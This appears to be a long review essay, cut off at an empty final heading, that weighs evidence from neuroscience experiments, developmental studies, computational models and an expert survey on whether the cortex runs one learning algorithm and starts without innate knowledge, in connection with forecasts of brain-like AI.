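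In *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) report teaching 12 blind and 14 sighted people to find their way by clicking and listening for echoes. After ten weeks, the primary visual cortex responded more strongly to echoes in the two groups combined. Norman and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the view that sensory cortex is strictly organised by sense. It also counts against Makin and Krakauer's belief that non-visual effects are mostly confined to higher visual areas. But greater activity in an area does not prove that the area helps, as S's case illustrates.

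### Language without the left hemisphere

In most people the left half of the brain dominates language. Advocates of cortical uniformity often point to people who lose that half early in life and learn to speak anyway. *How uniform is the neocortex?* cites a man who had the left half of his brain surgically removed when he was five. He has above-average intelligence, graduated from college and has held a steady job.

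Makin and Krakauer note that most children who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, although some develop normal language. In children with damage on the left side of the brain, scans show language activity in the matching areas on the right. A person born without a left temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple, had the same pattern. These areas on the right are also active during language in ordinary people, though less strongly, and damage to the right side around birth can also impair language. Adults who lose their language to a stroke on the left show a similar shift to the right but recover much less than children do.

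This flexibility is impressive, but it is rather weak evidence for a single cortical algorithm. The right hemisphere's language areas are nearly mirror images of the left's and have corresponding connections, so the two could share an algorithm that no other part of the cortex uses. A child whose language had moved into the touch cortex would be much stronger evidence.

Other parts of the cortex cannot always fully take over from a damaged visual cortex. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* describes a 21-year-old man who had strokes on both sides of his visual cortex by the time he was born and has no primary visual cortex. He could see fast-moving things and judge their direction, and he could make out fairly fine detail if he was free to move his head and eyes, but his sight was still severely impaired after two decades of experience.

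### Is it the same algorithm?

A shared algorithm would not guarantee that the man recovered his sight. Most visual signals enter the cortex through the primary visual area, and without it the remaining cortex may never get the input it would need to learn from. Recovery could also fail because the learning rate falls with age, or because an area's settings suit its old input. All three explanations are plausible, and the ferrets' poor acuity fits the last one. But together they make it hard to count any failure as evidence against uniformity, so support for the hypothesis has to come from successes.

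The successful cases all involve similar kinds of cortex. Auditory cortex processed visual input, a graft of visual cortex developed a structure typical of touch cortex, and language moved from one hemisphere to the matching area of the other. A single algorithm would explain all of these results, but so would perhaps three or four, with one shared by the sensory areas and another by the areas for language and planning. In that case, researchers would have more to discover than the ferret experiments suggest.

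The ferrets' early age is less of a problem for the forecast than it may seem, because building an AI from the brain's learning method requires the method a young cortex uses, whether or not a mature cortex can still take on new functions. But early age does leave room for the stem-cell picture, because the arriving signals could be selecting one of several learning rules while the tissue is immature. The rewiring experiments measured tuning, anatomy and behaviour, none of which identifies the rule by which synapses changed.

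Language in the visual cortex of people blind from birth is the largest change in function among these cases, because an area that normally processes edges takes on abilities that other animals barely have. If this finding holds up, it is the best evidence here that the cortical algorithm is general enough to matter for human-level AI. Studies that compare equally difficult tasks and then disrupt the responsive spots one at a time would resolve much of the doubt. If disrupting a spot impaired grammar but not equally hard arithmetic, it would be hard to attribute that spot's response to mental effort.

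Makin and Krakauer ask what would have happened if Sur's team had sent signals from the eyes to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the typical structure of a sensory area. If neurons there became tuned to the angles of edges and a ferret could use the signals to guide its movements, the case for one algorithm would be much stronger. If not, the similarity between sight and hearing would probably explain why the original experiment worked.

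## How much is already in place in the cortex before experience?

The argument's second premise is that cortex starts life with no knowledge. This could be false even though cortex can take on new work, as it did in the rewired ferrets. The premise rules out innate output that is useful to the animal, but allows innate wiring and learning biases. An orderly map of the eye in a newborn's visual cortex is therefore compatible with the premise, because the map is only layout. The premise would be false if the same cortex turned the newborn's eyes towards faces and no earlier activity could have taught it to.

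### How the areas form

In 1988 the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed that genes mark out the areas of the cortex very early. In this "protomap" hypothesis, the dividing cells that produce neurons already have different identities depending on their position, and they pass these identities on to the neurons. A year later Dennis O'Leary argued for a "protocortex", in which the neurons first form a uniform sheet and fibres arriving from the thalamus then give each part its identity.

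In 1999 two groups, one of them O'Leary's own, studied mutant mice in which thalamic fibres never reach the cortex. Genes that normally mark out different regions were still active in roughly their usual places. *The Developing, Aging Neocortex* lists both experiments among the evidence that early patterning does not depend on sensory input. But the fibres matter later, since removing them abolishes the distinction between primary and secondary visual areas.

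Most researchers now accept parts of both hypotheses. According to *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species*, genetic programmes first set the rough position of each area, and signals from thalamic fibres then refine the borders and give the area its function. In the genetic step, small groups of cells release chemicals that become weaker with distance. These gradients control how active certain genes are, so a cell's mix of active genes reflects its position.

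There is less evidence from humans, and it is slightly less clear-cut. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* reports a partial protomap in the second trimester of pregnancy, clearest at the front and back ends of the cortex. Between those ends, the genes that distinguish areas change quickly and differ between cell types.

None of this counts against learning from scratch, because a gradient can determine where the visual cortex goes without containing any information about what the world looks like. Gradients may even help advocates of a single algorithm, since a few overlapping ones would be a plausible source of the small number of settings they need.

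### Maps made before the eyes open

Genes and early activity together produce maps as well as borders. In a newborn macaque, the whole visual system already consists of maps in which neighbouring spots of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, report similar maps in human newborns, and maps of the body in the areas for touch and movement. People blind from birth keep their visual maps.

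Chemical markers guide the growing fibres to roughly the right places, and spontaneous activity then makes their connections more precise. When a wave of activity crosses the retina, neighbouring cells fire at almost the same moment and distant cells at different times. If a cortical neuron strengthens synapses that are active together, it will end up with strong input from one small patch of retina. Some of the order in a newborn's visual cortex may therefore be learned, which Byrnes's definition allows.

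A commenter on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* thought the evidence from animals was harder to explain away. When researchers sew an animal's eyelids shut before it first sees, its visual cortex still develops neurons tuned to the angles of edges. Animals can also navigate almost as soon as their eyes open. But retinal waves continue behind closed eyelids, so the tuning could still be learned from them, and the brainstem could be controlling the navigation.

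If the cortex gets its early tuning by learning from a signal the genome has arranged, an engineer could generate artificial waves and feed them to a copy of the algorithm. The tuning would be much harder to reproduce if genes had set thousands of synapses individually. A biologist could reasonably object that learning from such a signal is learning in name only, but this matters less to an engineer.

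### Firing sequences in tissue without senses

Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025), in *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, recorded from organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells that receive no sensory input. They placed organoid slices on a chip with 26,400 recording sites and recorded from 1,024 sites at a time.

The neurons fired in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds, separated by quieter periods of up to several seconds. In eight human organoids, an average of 28% of the recorded neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and they reached their peak firing rates in much the same order each time. When the researchers shuffled the spikes while preserving each neuron's average rate, the order vanished. Mouse organoids and slices of touch cortex from newborn mice produced similar sequences, but flat cultures of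 mouse neurons, which had lost their normal arrangement, did not.

Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that such sequences depend on an architecture that forms during development, not on experience. The comparison with flat cultures supports this conclusion. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes much further, claiming that the brain is "preconfigured with instructions about how to navigate and interact with the world". The experiment did not test this, because an organoid has no world to navigate. A repeated sequence is also not necessarily useful. For example, an untrained photograph classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, but the answer is worthless.

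The organoids had also been firing for months. Drugs that blocked the excitatory synapses abolished the sequences, but blocking the synapses during a recording can't show whether earlier activity had shaped the sequences. Tal Sharf, who led the work, compares his findings to an operating system. The comparison fits Byrnes's view quite well, since a new computer has an operating system but none of its owner's files.

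Van der Molen and colleagues cite a finding about the hippocampus that is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. In the third week after birth, a rodent's hippocampus produces sequences of neural activity resembling those it will later produce as the animal runs along a track, and extra experience that week does not improve them. This could mean that the animal inherits some knowledge of space. It could also mean that the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns them to places as the animal meets them, like page numbers in an empty notebook. Only the second explanation fits learning from scratch.

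### Three questions about any newborn ability

Useful behaviour is a more direct test than firing patterns. Byrnes asks three questions whenever someone reports that a newborn can do something clever.

Some laboratories find that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues and others don't, though textbooks have reported the imitation for decades. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so the gesture may be a general response to anything interesting. Byrnes became wary after seeing two respected books present the imitation as established fact.

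Next, Byrnes asks whether the baby could already have learned the behaviour. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and a fetus can hear. In one experiment, researchers laid newborns with French mothers face down on a sort of miniature skateboard, and the babies moved their limbs more when they heard French than when they heard English. The effect may not be real, since the researchers could not reproduce it with babies of English-speaking mothers. Even if it is, the babies had months in the womb to become familiar with French.

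The third question is which part of the brain produces the behaviour. In the 1980s some psychologists tried to prove that newborns see with their cortex. They showed babies tilted bars until the babies lost interest, then tilted the bars the other way, and the babies looked again. The researchers took this as evidence that the cortex was working because they assumed that only the cortex had neurons tuned to angles. Others later found such neurons in the superior colliculus and the retina.

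### Does the cortex control a newborn's movements?

In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex can't yet control the eyes, face or limbs at birth, so nearly all newborn behaviour must come from elsewhere, mostly the brainstem.

Their best evidence comes from animals. In rats, electrical stimulation of the primary motor cortex does not produce movement until about 25 days after birth. Before that, its neurons fire only after a limb has moved, so they register the movement rather than cause it. The red nucleus, in the midbrain, can already move a rat's forelimb at one week. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulation of the motor cortex produces movement at only 5% of sites, compared with about 67% by three months.

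Researchers cannot do the same experiment on babies, but strokes provide a rough substitute. A stroke in the motor cortex can paralyse an adult at once, but a similar stroke around the time of birth causes no detectable disability at first, and signs of cerebral palsy typically take at least six months to appear. *More Than a Small Brain* suggests that evolution might have delayed the motor cortex's influence because an immature motor structure that could already move the body would disrupt whatever the animal was doing. One would also expect such disruption from a cortex that starts out producing random signals.

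Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, object that adult thinking also relies on loops between the cortex and the structures beneath it. They propose that the cortex's influence on behaviour starts weak and grows over the first year. In *Infant action and cognition* (2023), Blumberg and Adolph add that macaques follow the same timetable as rats and cats, allowing for their different rates of development. They therefore doubt that the human motor cortex can produce movement before six months. They acknowledge finding no cortical stimulation studies of eye movements in any species, which matters because most claims about clever newborns depend on where the babies look.

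I think the two sides are closer on learning than their titles imply, since Liu and colleagues also suggest that input from the lower structures may initially drive learning in the cortex. But neither account shows that the cortex becomes useful by learning. A cortex that matured on a genetic timetable, as teeth do, would also have no influence at birth and a good deal by the first birthday. Blumberg and Adolph's evidence therefore strongly supports the idea that the cortex starts out useless, at least for movement, but gives almost no support to the idea that learning makes it useful.

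### A worked case: newborns and faces

Babies seem to like faces from the first day. National Geographic's *How we learn to see faces* (2013) describes a 1999 study in which newborns preferred a crude drawing of a lightbulb-shaped head, with squares for the eyes and nose, to the same drawing with the nose above the eyes.

The experiment is probably sound evidence of a crude bias in babies that happens to pick out faces. Both drawings contain the same squares, so brightness and contrast can't explain the preference. But the version with two squares at the top is also top-heavy, and a baby might prefer top-heavy patterns without having any notion of a face.

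Newborns cannot have learned to prefer faces by sight in the womb, and retinal waves contain no faces, but they may have seen a few faces before being tested. Experiments on monkeys can exclude this, but researchers dispute the results. *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing faces still preferred them. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) point out in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* that the preference was not statistically significant in the deprived monkeys. Another study found signs of a coarse preference in three-week-old rhesus macaques that had never seen a face. Some innate bias looks more likely than not.

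The superior colliculus is a good candidate for the part of the brain that directs newborns' gaze towards faces. It receives signals directly from the eyes, can move them, and works soon after birth in kittens. In 1991 the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that structures beneath the cortex direct this early looking and that cortical mechanisms take over later. Livingstone, who rejects the idea of an innate template of a face, supports this account.

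If these answers are right, newborns' preference for faces is innate and useful, and the cortex doesn't produce it. The theory that the cortex learns from scratch requires all three to be true. The brainstem would also help teach the cortex, because a baby whose eyes keep turning to faces gives its cortex many examples of them. The third answer is the weakest, because there is no direct evidence that the cortex doesn't move a newborn's eyes.

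### Face areas in young infants

Adults have several cortical areas that respond more to faces than to anything else. One, the fusiform face area on the underside of the brain, helps identify whose face it is. A second, in the superior temporal sulcus at the side, responds to moving faces and to voices. A third, in the medial prefrontal cortex between the two frontal lobes, responds to faces that matter personally to the viewer. If the cortex learned about faces gradually from the eyes inward, the fusiform area should start responding to them first and the prefrontal area much later.

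Brain scans of awake infants contradict this. *Origins of face responses in the human cortex* (Saxe and Kosakowski, 2025) describes a study that collected usable data from 65 infants aged two to nine months as they watched films of faces, hands and feet, toys, and landscapes. All three areas responded selectively to faces, even in infants younger than five months. Selectivity rose slightly with age in each area, but the increase was too small to distinguish from no change. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kosakowski's group that also found selective responses to scenes and bodies in infants.

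These findings count against slow learning that spreads from the back of the cortex to the front, but they do not rule out fast learning in several areas at once, because a two-month-old has already spent many hours looking at faces. Saxe and Kosakowski say that researchers still need to test how much maturation and learning each contribute.

The timing is also puzzling, because macaques mature much faster than humans, yet their equivalent areas, called face patches, become detectable only at 150 to 200 days. Arcaro and Livingstone suspect that early responses to films of faces, in both species, reflect simpler features such as the position of movement on the screen. This is a fair concern, though the comparison with toys, hands and feet partly answers it. The scans of young macaques may also miss early face selectivity, since electrodes have found face-selective neurons in monkeys only five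 and a half weeks old.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

To test whether experience matters, Arcaro and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see faces and compared them with four that had grown up among other monkeys. Staff handled the three several times a day, always wearing welders' masks. The three had toys and furry surrogate mothers, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain.

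By 200 days of age, the ordinary monkeys had four or five face patches in the expected places. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent responses or none. The rest of their visual cortex seemed normal, with patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places and the same maps of the visual field. Their hand patches were, if anything, larger than usual, perhaps because gloved hands were the most interesting things they regularly saw. In photographs, the ordinary monkeys looked mostly at faces and the deprived monkeys mostly at hands.

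The experiment is small, but it separates layout from content better than anything else here. Without exposure to faces, the maps formed but the face patches did not, whereas a cortex that simply matured on a timetable should have produced both.

The monkeys could still have been born with a face area that withered from disuse. As Arcaro and colleagues point out, nobody has found a face patch in a newborn. They also argue that an innate ability that needs experience to survive is hard to tell from a learned one. But a pretrained network that loses an ability it never uses is different from a network that never had it, and the difference matters for how much knowledge evolution supplies. The monkeys could also have been born with a preference for looking at faces that later faded. The researchers could have missed it because, to protect the experiment, they didn't show the monkeys photographs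 of faces before the animals were 90 days old.

If learning creates face patches, something must explain why they appear in the same places in nearly every animal. Arcaro and colleagues think the visual maps explain this. The parts of the maps that represent the centre of gaze respond best to small, curved details, and those that represent the edges of vision respond best to large, straight ones. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces fall in the centre, and face patches form there. Scenes fill the whole view, and scene patches form in the parts that represent its edges.

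The theory can explain specialised areas that evolution cannot have selected for. Monkeys that learn to tell printed symbols apart develop symbol patches in consistent places. People who can read have an area for text, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one that responds to its characters.

People blind from birth are the hardest case for this theory. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that their fusiform area responds selectively when they feel 3D-printed faces. They have never looked at a face, so the centre of gaze cannot explain the area's location. But they have touched faces and heard people talk about them, so the result does not show that the selectivity is innate. The area's connections may explain its location instead. Saxe and Kosakowski suggest that the prefrontal area might help to shape the fusiform one by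 signalling, from a voice or a touch, that a moment is socially important. Such inherited connections would count as layout, but they could be intricate, and an engineer copying the cortex might need to reproduce them.

All this evidence concerns the senses and movement, where researchers can withhold an experience from an animal and see what fails to develop. Brain scans show that infants' language areas respond to sentences before the infants can talk, but infants hear speech even in the womb, and researchers cannot ethically raise a child without it. For language and planning, the abilities that matter most to the forecast, the claim that the cortex starts without knowledge rests mainly on an analogy with vision.

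## Has anyone found a common algorithm?

The best evidence that the cortex runs one algorithm would be software that uses that algorithm to do what the cortex does. Of the several candidate algorithms, a few do one or two things well, but none yet reproduces the range of what the cortex does. The case for a common algorithm therefore still relies on Mountcastle's inference that cortical areas that look alike compute alike.

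Similar anatomy doesn't guarantee a shared algorithm. An engineer can wire thousands of copies of one kind of logic gate into a circuit that adds numbers or into one that stores them. At low magnification the two circuits would look much the same, because they differ only in which gate connects to which. Different anatomy doesn't rule out a shared algorithm either, since the same program can run on chips of quite different design. Anatomical similarity makes a shared algorithm more likely, but how much more depends on how much of the computation lies in details that anatomists can't see.

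### Ten computations or one?

In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, with Marblestone and Dean, proposes that the cortex has a set of different elementary computations, which it combines in different ways, much as a processor has a set of basic instructions. They suggest that genes could finish the "last mile" of wiring differently in each area. For example, two kinds of layer 5 cell might have the same shape but different chemical tags. One kind would connect to cells with a matching tag, while the other would adjust its connections according to activity.

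Some of their evidence is about how the parts behave, which is harder to dismiss than a difference in cell counts. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen instead, which may help neurons there stay active after a stimulus has gone.

Marcus and colleagues list ten possible computations in a table, including rapid classification, gain control (adjusting a neuron's response to the overall level of activity), working memory, decision making, putting events in order, and variable binding. Variable binding means attaching a value to a placeholder, as a listener does when working out which word in a sentence is the subject. They tentatively assign several of the ten to particular brain areas, such as working memory to the prefrontal cortex. They call the table a preliminary guess and are committed only to the idea that there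 are many such computations.

*Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020) replies point by point and tries to get all ten from one algorithm. The algorithm builds many small models, each of which predicts that other models, or signals from outside the cortex, will be on or off. Models that don't contradict each other can combine, so models for "purple" and "jar" can form a model for "purple jar". Gain control and the ordering of events would be parts of the algorithm everywhere in the cortex. Decision making would come from the basal ganglia, which learn to boost the cortical patterns that tend to precede a reward.

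Byrnes's reply is good on sequences. People learn what a splash looks like as easily as what a still object looks like, which suggests that vision handles time too. The reply is thin on working memory, where Byrnes proposes that models fade gradually once they fall out of use but admits to not having looked into it. The example for variable binding is the sentence "You jump", in which a model for a noun followed by a verb combines with models for the two words. But a listener also knows that "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog" describe the same event. This requires attaching the dog to the role of chaser whatever the word order, and Byrnes doesn't explain how that happens. Byrnes later added a warning that the post contains mistakes and stays online for historical interest only.

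A better answer is that the cortex might acquire all ten computations through one learning algorithm, without each being built in, because the table describes what an adult cortex does. Marcus and colleagues themselves mention an artificial network that learned to control a separate memory, through the same kind of gradual weight adjustment as the photograph classifier, and seemed to pick up procedures that require variable binding. This answers the objection based on the table, but not the suggestion that the rules for changing synapses differ between areas. If those rules differ, there is more than one learning algorithm, even if the results are similar.

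Two of their other arguments have lost force. They argued that nearly forty years of searching had produced no agreement on a canonical circuit. But they offer four rival accounts of how the brain might do variable binding, so there is no agreement on the separate computations either. In their *Science* essay, *The atoms of neural computation*, they also wrote that software of uniform design had made little progress with reasoning or natural language. Today's language models repeat one kind of layer many times and handle both. That doesn't show that the cortex is uniform, but it removes a reason for thinking that a uniform system couldn't do what the cortex does.

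Marblestone has since become one of Byrnes's most visible supporters, without fully changing sides. In Asterisk, Marblestone endorses the division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, and agrees with Byrnes that studying how the steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem may help make AI safe. In explaining Byrnes's view, the essay describes the cortex as fairly consistent in structure and rather like an untrained network, but it doesn't name a cortical algorithm or withdraw the 2014 argument. The two positions are also compatible, because one learning rule could produce a variety of computations if evolution sends a different training signal to each part of the cortex, as Marblestone has long suggested.

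### The main candidates

The neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin proposed a canonical microcircuit in which neighbouring excitatory neurons amplify one another while shared inhibition holds the total down. The result is a soft competition. If neuron i receives input xᵢ, its share of the output is roughly

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

where T sets how fierce the competition is. With inputs of 3, 2 and 1 and T = 1, the three neurons get 67%, 24% and 9% of the output. With T = 0.5, the first gets 87%. According to Marcus and colleagues, theorists have shown that such circuits are versatile, and that adding a rule based on the timing of spikes lets them approximate simple statistical inference. But the competition is a component. It appears in many models of the brain and in language models too, so finding it all over the cortex would leave open what the cortex does with it.

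Predictive coding is a more ambitious proposal, in which each area predicts the activity of the area below it. Certain neurons subtract the prediction from the input and pass on only the difference. If the prediction is 8, an input of 10 gives an error of +2, and no input gives an error of −8. A neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, so the usual version has separate populations for positive and negative errors.

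Experiments on animals have given mixed support. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* describes cells that respond when an expected sound fails to come. This is good evidence because there is no sound for the cells to respond to. In the mouse primary visual cortex, however, *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* reports that surprise strengthens individual neurons' ordinary response to a picture, but the neurons do not signal how the picture differs from what the animal expected. The researchers acknowledge that this information may be spread across many neurons or held in another area.

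*Prediction-error signals in anterior cingulate cortex drive task-switching* reports that, in mice that had learned to expect a smell, 9% of the neurons recorded in the anterior cingulate cortex signalled prediction errors. The primary visual cortex had almost none during the same task. The two areas may use different algorithms, or the visual cortex may simply have little reason to predict smells. A fairer test would measure how each area responds to unexpected input of the kind it normally processes.

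Studies of people are also inconclusive. *The influence of temporal context on vision over multiple time scales* reports that the brain represents unexpected events more precisely than expected ones. This fits the idea that neurons become less sensitive to expected input, and contradicts a rival account in which expectation sharpens their responses. *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating‐Evoked Event‐Related Potentials* reports that telling people which striped pattern was likely to appear had little detectable effect on the brain's electrical response to it.

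The evidence that the cortex makes predictions seems stronger than the evidence for error neurons. *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns* reports that cortical tissue kept alive in a dish can learn when the next event is due, without help from the rest of the brain. This is consistent with Hawkins's proposal, but also with almost every other candidate in this section, because nearly all of them involve prediction. They differ on how the cortex learns from wrong predictions.

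### Can the brain do backpropagation?

Backpropagation is the method that corrects the photograph classifier's weights layer by layer. Many scientists have thought that real neurons could not use it. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) argues that the cortex does something equivalent, and that nothing else would be powerful enough.

In O'Reilly's theory, the same cortical neurons carry a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the outcome. The change in their activity is the error, so the cortex doesn't need separate error neurons. The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, supplies both the prediction and the outcome. Many ordinary connections from higher areas of the cortex set up the prediction there, then a few very strong connections from lower areas fire in a burst and impose the outcome. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the cortex, where two-way connections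 between areas spread the difference. Each synapse compares a fast running average of its activity with a slow one and strengthens if the fast one is higher. O'Reilly suggests that two competing enzymes make the comparison.

Jang and colleagues, a team that included O'Reilly, tested the last step in living tissue in a dish. They made a sending neuron and a receiving neuron fire together for 200 milliseconds, changing the rate halfway through in some trials, and repeated each pattern ten times:

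| First 100 ms | Second 100 ms | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 spikes a second | 50 spikes a second | stronger |
| 50 spikes a second | 25 spikes a second | weaker |
| 25 spikes a second | 25 spikes a second | no lasting change |
| 50 spikes a second | 50 spikes a second | no lasting change |

The last row is interesting because most theories of the synapse are based on Donald Hebb's idea that neurons that fire together strengthen their connection. Under the usual version of that idea, steady firing at the high rate should have strengthened the synapse most, since it involved the most activity.

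The result is a success for the theory, but a narrow one. It shows that a synapse can respond to a change over time as the theory requires, but not that the cortex uses such changes to pass errors between areas. It also won't bear on whether learning is uniform across the cortex until somebody repeats it in several areas. O'Reilly argues mainly by elimination that the cortex must approximate backpropagation, because no other method has scaled to powerful AI. But this only rules out methods that engineers have tried on computers, and the cortex may use one they haven't found. O'Reilly also accepts that output neurons in the cortex probably have a second, much faster form of learning, so even this theory doesn't quite reduce learning to a single rule. O'Reilly ends the paper by calling for more tests.

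Other researchers have tried to do without backward errors. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026) describes an artificial network that uses a local learning rule, and compares it with recordings from 50 sessions in which mice saw a flash of light. Activity rose through the levels in a similar cascade in the network and the mice. But the network had learned to detect mismatches in meaning, while the mice only saw flashes. Many hierarchical networks would probably produce this kind of cascade.

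### Columns as memories

*Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, June 2026) makes a quite different proposal. It answers Mountcastle's open question by suggesting that every column is an auto-associative memory, which recovers a whole pattern from part of it. A pattern here is a set of active neurons. Suppose a column stores the set {3, 17, 42, 88}. It switches on links from every pair in the set, such as 3 and 17, to all four members. If neurons 3, 17 and 42 later become active, they form three pairs, each linked to neuron 88. Neuron 88 then gets three votes, as many as each of the neurons already active, so the column fills in the missing member.

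The number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for a thousand neurons, and Overmann thinks this is why the cortex consists of small columns instead of one huge memory. The core of the method fits in 50 lines of code. Overmann takes this as a strong sign that the method is biologically plausible, but it is a weak one, because many short programs have nothing to do with the brain. Overmann also thinks that the cerebellum runs a variant of the same algorithm. If so, something other than the algorithm must explain why people can manage without a cerebellum but not without a cortex. The proposal is one person's work and rests on an analogy with known anatomy, a kind of inference that itself needs support.

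### What Monty can do

Hawkins's theory has gone further towards a working system than most of its rivals. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative tests of Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's software, named after Mountcastle.

The task was to name a household object and work out which way it was turned. The team used a standard collection of 77 objects, including mugs, cutlery and boxes of food, and showed them to Monty one at a time in a simulator. At each step, a sensor gives Monty the position, slope, curvature and colour of only a small patch of the object.

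During training, the team gave Monty each object's identity and orientation. Monty scanned each object in 14 positions, corresponding to the faces and corners of a cube, and stored what it found as points in a three-dimensional model. In the tests, it kept a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation and a location on the object. Every movement updated the locations, and every new patch raised or lowered the score of each hypothesis. Colour could only raise a score, while a surface sloping the wrong way could lower it, so shape counted for more. Monty stopped when one hypothesis was far enough ahead or after 500 steps.

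| Test | Objects named correctly | Typical (median) error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Positions seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New positions | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New positions and noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time, and people would struggle to tell many of these objects apart if they were all blue. A second set of tests covered two of Hawkins's main ideas. Voting between several modules greatly reduced the number of steps and left accuracy about the same. Letting Monty choose movements that would distinguish between its two best hypotheses helped less, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% in a version that already followed edges and curves.

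Leadholm and colleagues then compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard kind of image network. They kept Monty's sensor in one place, so it couldn't see the back of an object. After a single view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly and a transformer trained from scratch about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. Only a transformer pretrained on 14 million other images did as well at naming, and it was worse at judging rotation. When the objects were learned one at a time, without going back to earlier ones, Monty remembered nearly all of them, while the transformer mostly forgot the old ones as it learned the new. Training the pretrained transformer also took about 528 million times as much arithmetic as training Monty.

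These are good results, but the comparison favours Monty in some ways. The figure of 528 million includes the transformer's training on more than 21,000 ImageNet categories, which happens once and would serve for many other tasks. More importantly, Monty's designers gave it three-dimensional geometry. It receives the position of every patch in a shared coordinate system and calculates rotations exactly, whereas the transformer has to learn from images what rotation does. This is partly the point, since Hawkins believes that columns have such coordinate systems too. But the tests show that built-in geometry is useful for recognising solid objects, which roboticists already knew. Leadholm and colleagues say that the closest earlier work comes from robotics, where similar methods tell a robot where it is on a map. They weren't aiming for biological realism, so Monty's success is only slight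 evidence about what columns do.

Monty also learns by Hebbian association, linking what it senses to where it senses it. Leadholm and colleagues regard this as the established way brains learn and consider backpropagation hard to reconcile with biology. O'Reilly calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" for training many-layered networks. Two of the most developed proposals for a common algorithm therefore disagree about its most basic part, so at least one is wrong about the cortex.

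Monty's tests used single, rigid objects that stayed still, and a teacher supplied the answers during training. They didn't cover objects made of other objects, things that move by themselves, or actions that change the world. The computation needed to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows, which would be a serious problem for a system that knew as many as a person does. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that Monty keeps track of where features are but not the order in which it encounters them, so sliding from a smooth part to an edge gives it the same evidence as sliding back. Stored sequences were central to Hawkins's theory in 2004.

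Clay and colleagues want the design to handle anything the cortex can, including language, abstract concepts and other people's minds. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) set out plans to add capabilities, build a platform and attract more contributors, but it contained no new test results. So far, Monty is a promising method for one job that the cortex does.

### Repeated modules in artificial networks

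Another question is whether it is a good idea in general to build an intelligent system from copies of a single part. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, reviewed experiments by many groups that had tried it. In some, every module has the same design but learns its own weights. In others, the modules share one set of weights, so they remain identical after training and behave differently only because they receive different inputs.

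Modules with shared weights tend to become generalists, able to fill whatever role their position calls for. For example, some robots with a copy of one module in each part of their body keep working after losing a limb or adapt to bodies they never trained on. This makes it easier to believe that identical columns could do very different work. However, Kvalsund and Lepperød found the benefits of repeating a module less consistent when the copies didn't share weights, and the cortex's columns almost certainly don't. A column for the left thumb and a column for the edge of vision may follow the same learning rule, but each has its own synapses with their own strengths. The review also notes that the field lacks theoretical results to explain when repetition should help.

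### Asking the neuroscientists

The experiments don't settle the matter, so it would be useful to know what most neuroscientists believe. To find out, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos sent three questions to 135 experts, all invited speakers at one of two conferences, and got six replies (*Survey on cortical uniformity*).

On the first question, one person said the cortex repeats a few simple structures, and three said each area has different building blocks. On the second, one said genes directly encode how each area processes information, and four said they encode only its location, extent and rough connections. On the third, all six said that even a rough understanding of the cortex would require studying each area in depth, and rejected the alternative that understanding one area would give an almost complete picture.

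Six of 135 people responded, about 4%, and they may have been those with the strongest views. Sevilla and Villalobos didn't treat the sample as representative and asked readers to guess how a larger one would have answered. A commenter on the post calculated a 99% chance that most of a larger group would agree with the six on the third question. If every possible share of experts who agree is equally likely at the start, six agreements out of six give a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99%, that the share is above half. But this assumes that the six were drawn at random from the field, and the low response rate is a reason to doubt that.

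More replies might not have helped much, because the questions were flawed. One expert objected that the first two left no room for the view that areas become different as the brain develops. The third is ambiguous. A neuroscientist could believe that every area runs the same learning algorithm and still say that each needs its own study, since the visual cortex and the language areas have learned different things. To inform the forecast, surveyors would have to ask whether synapses change by the same rule in both.

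## How hard would it be to get from the cortex to a working AI?

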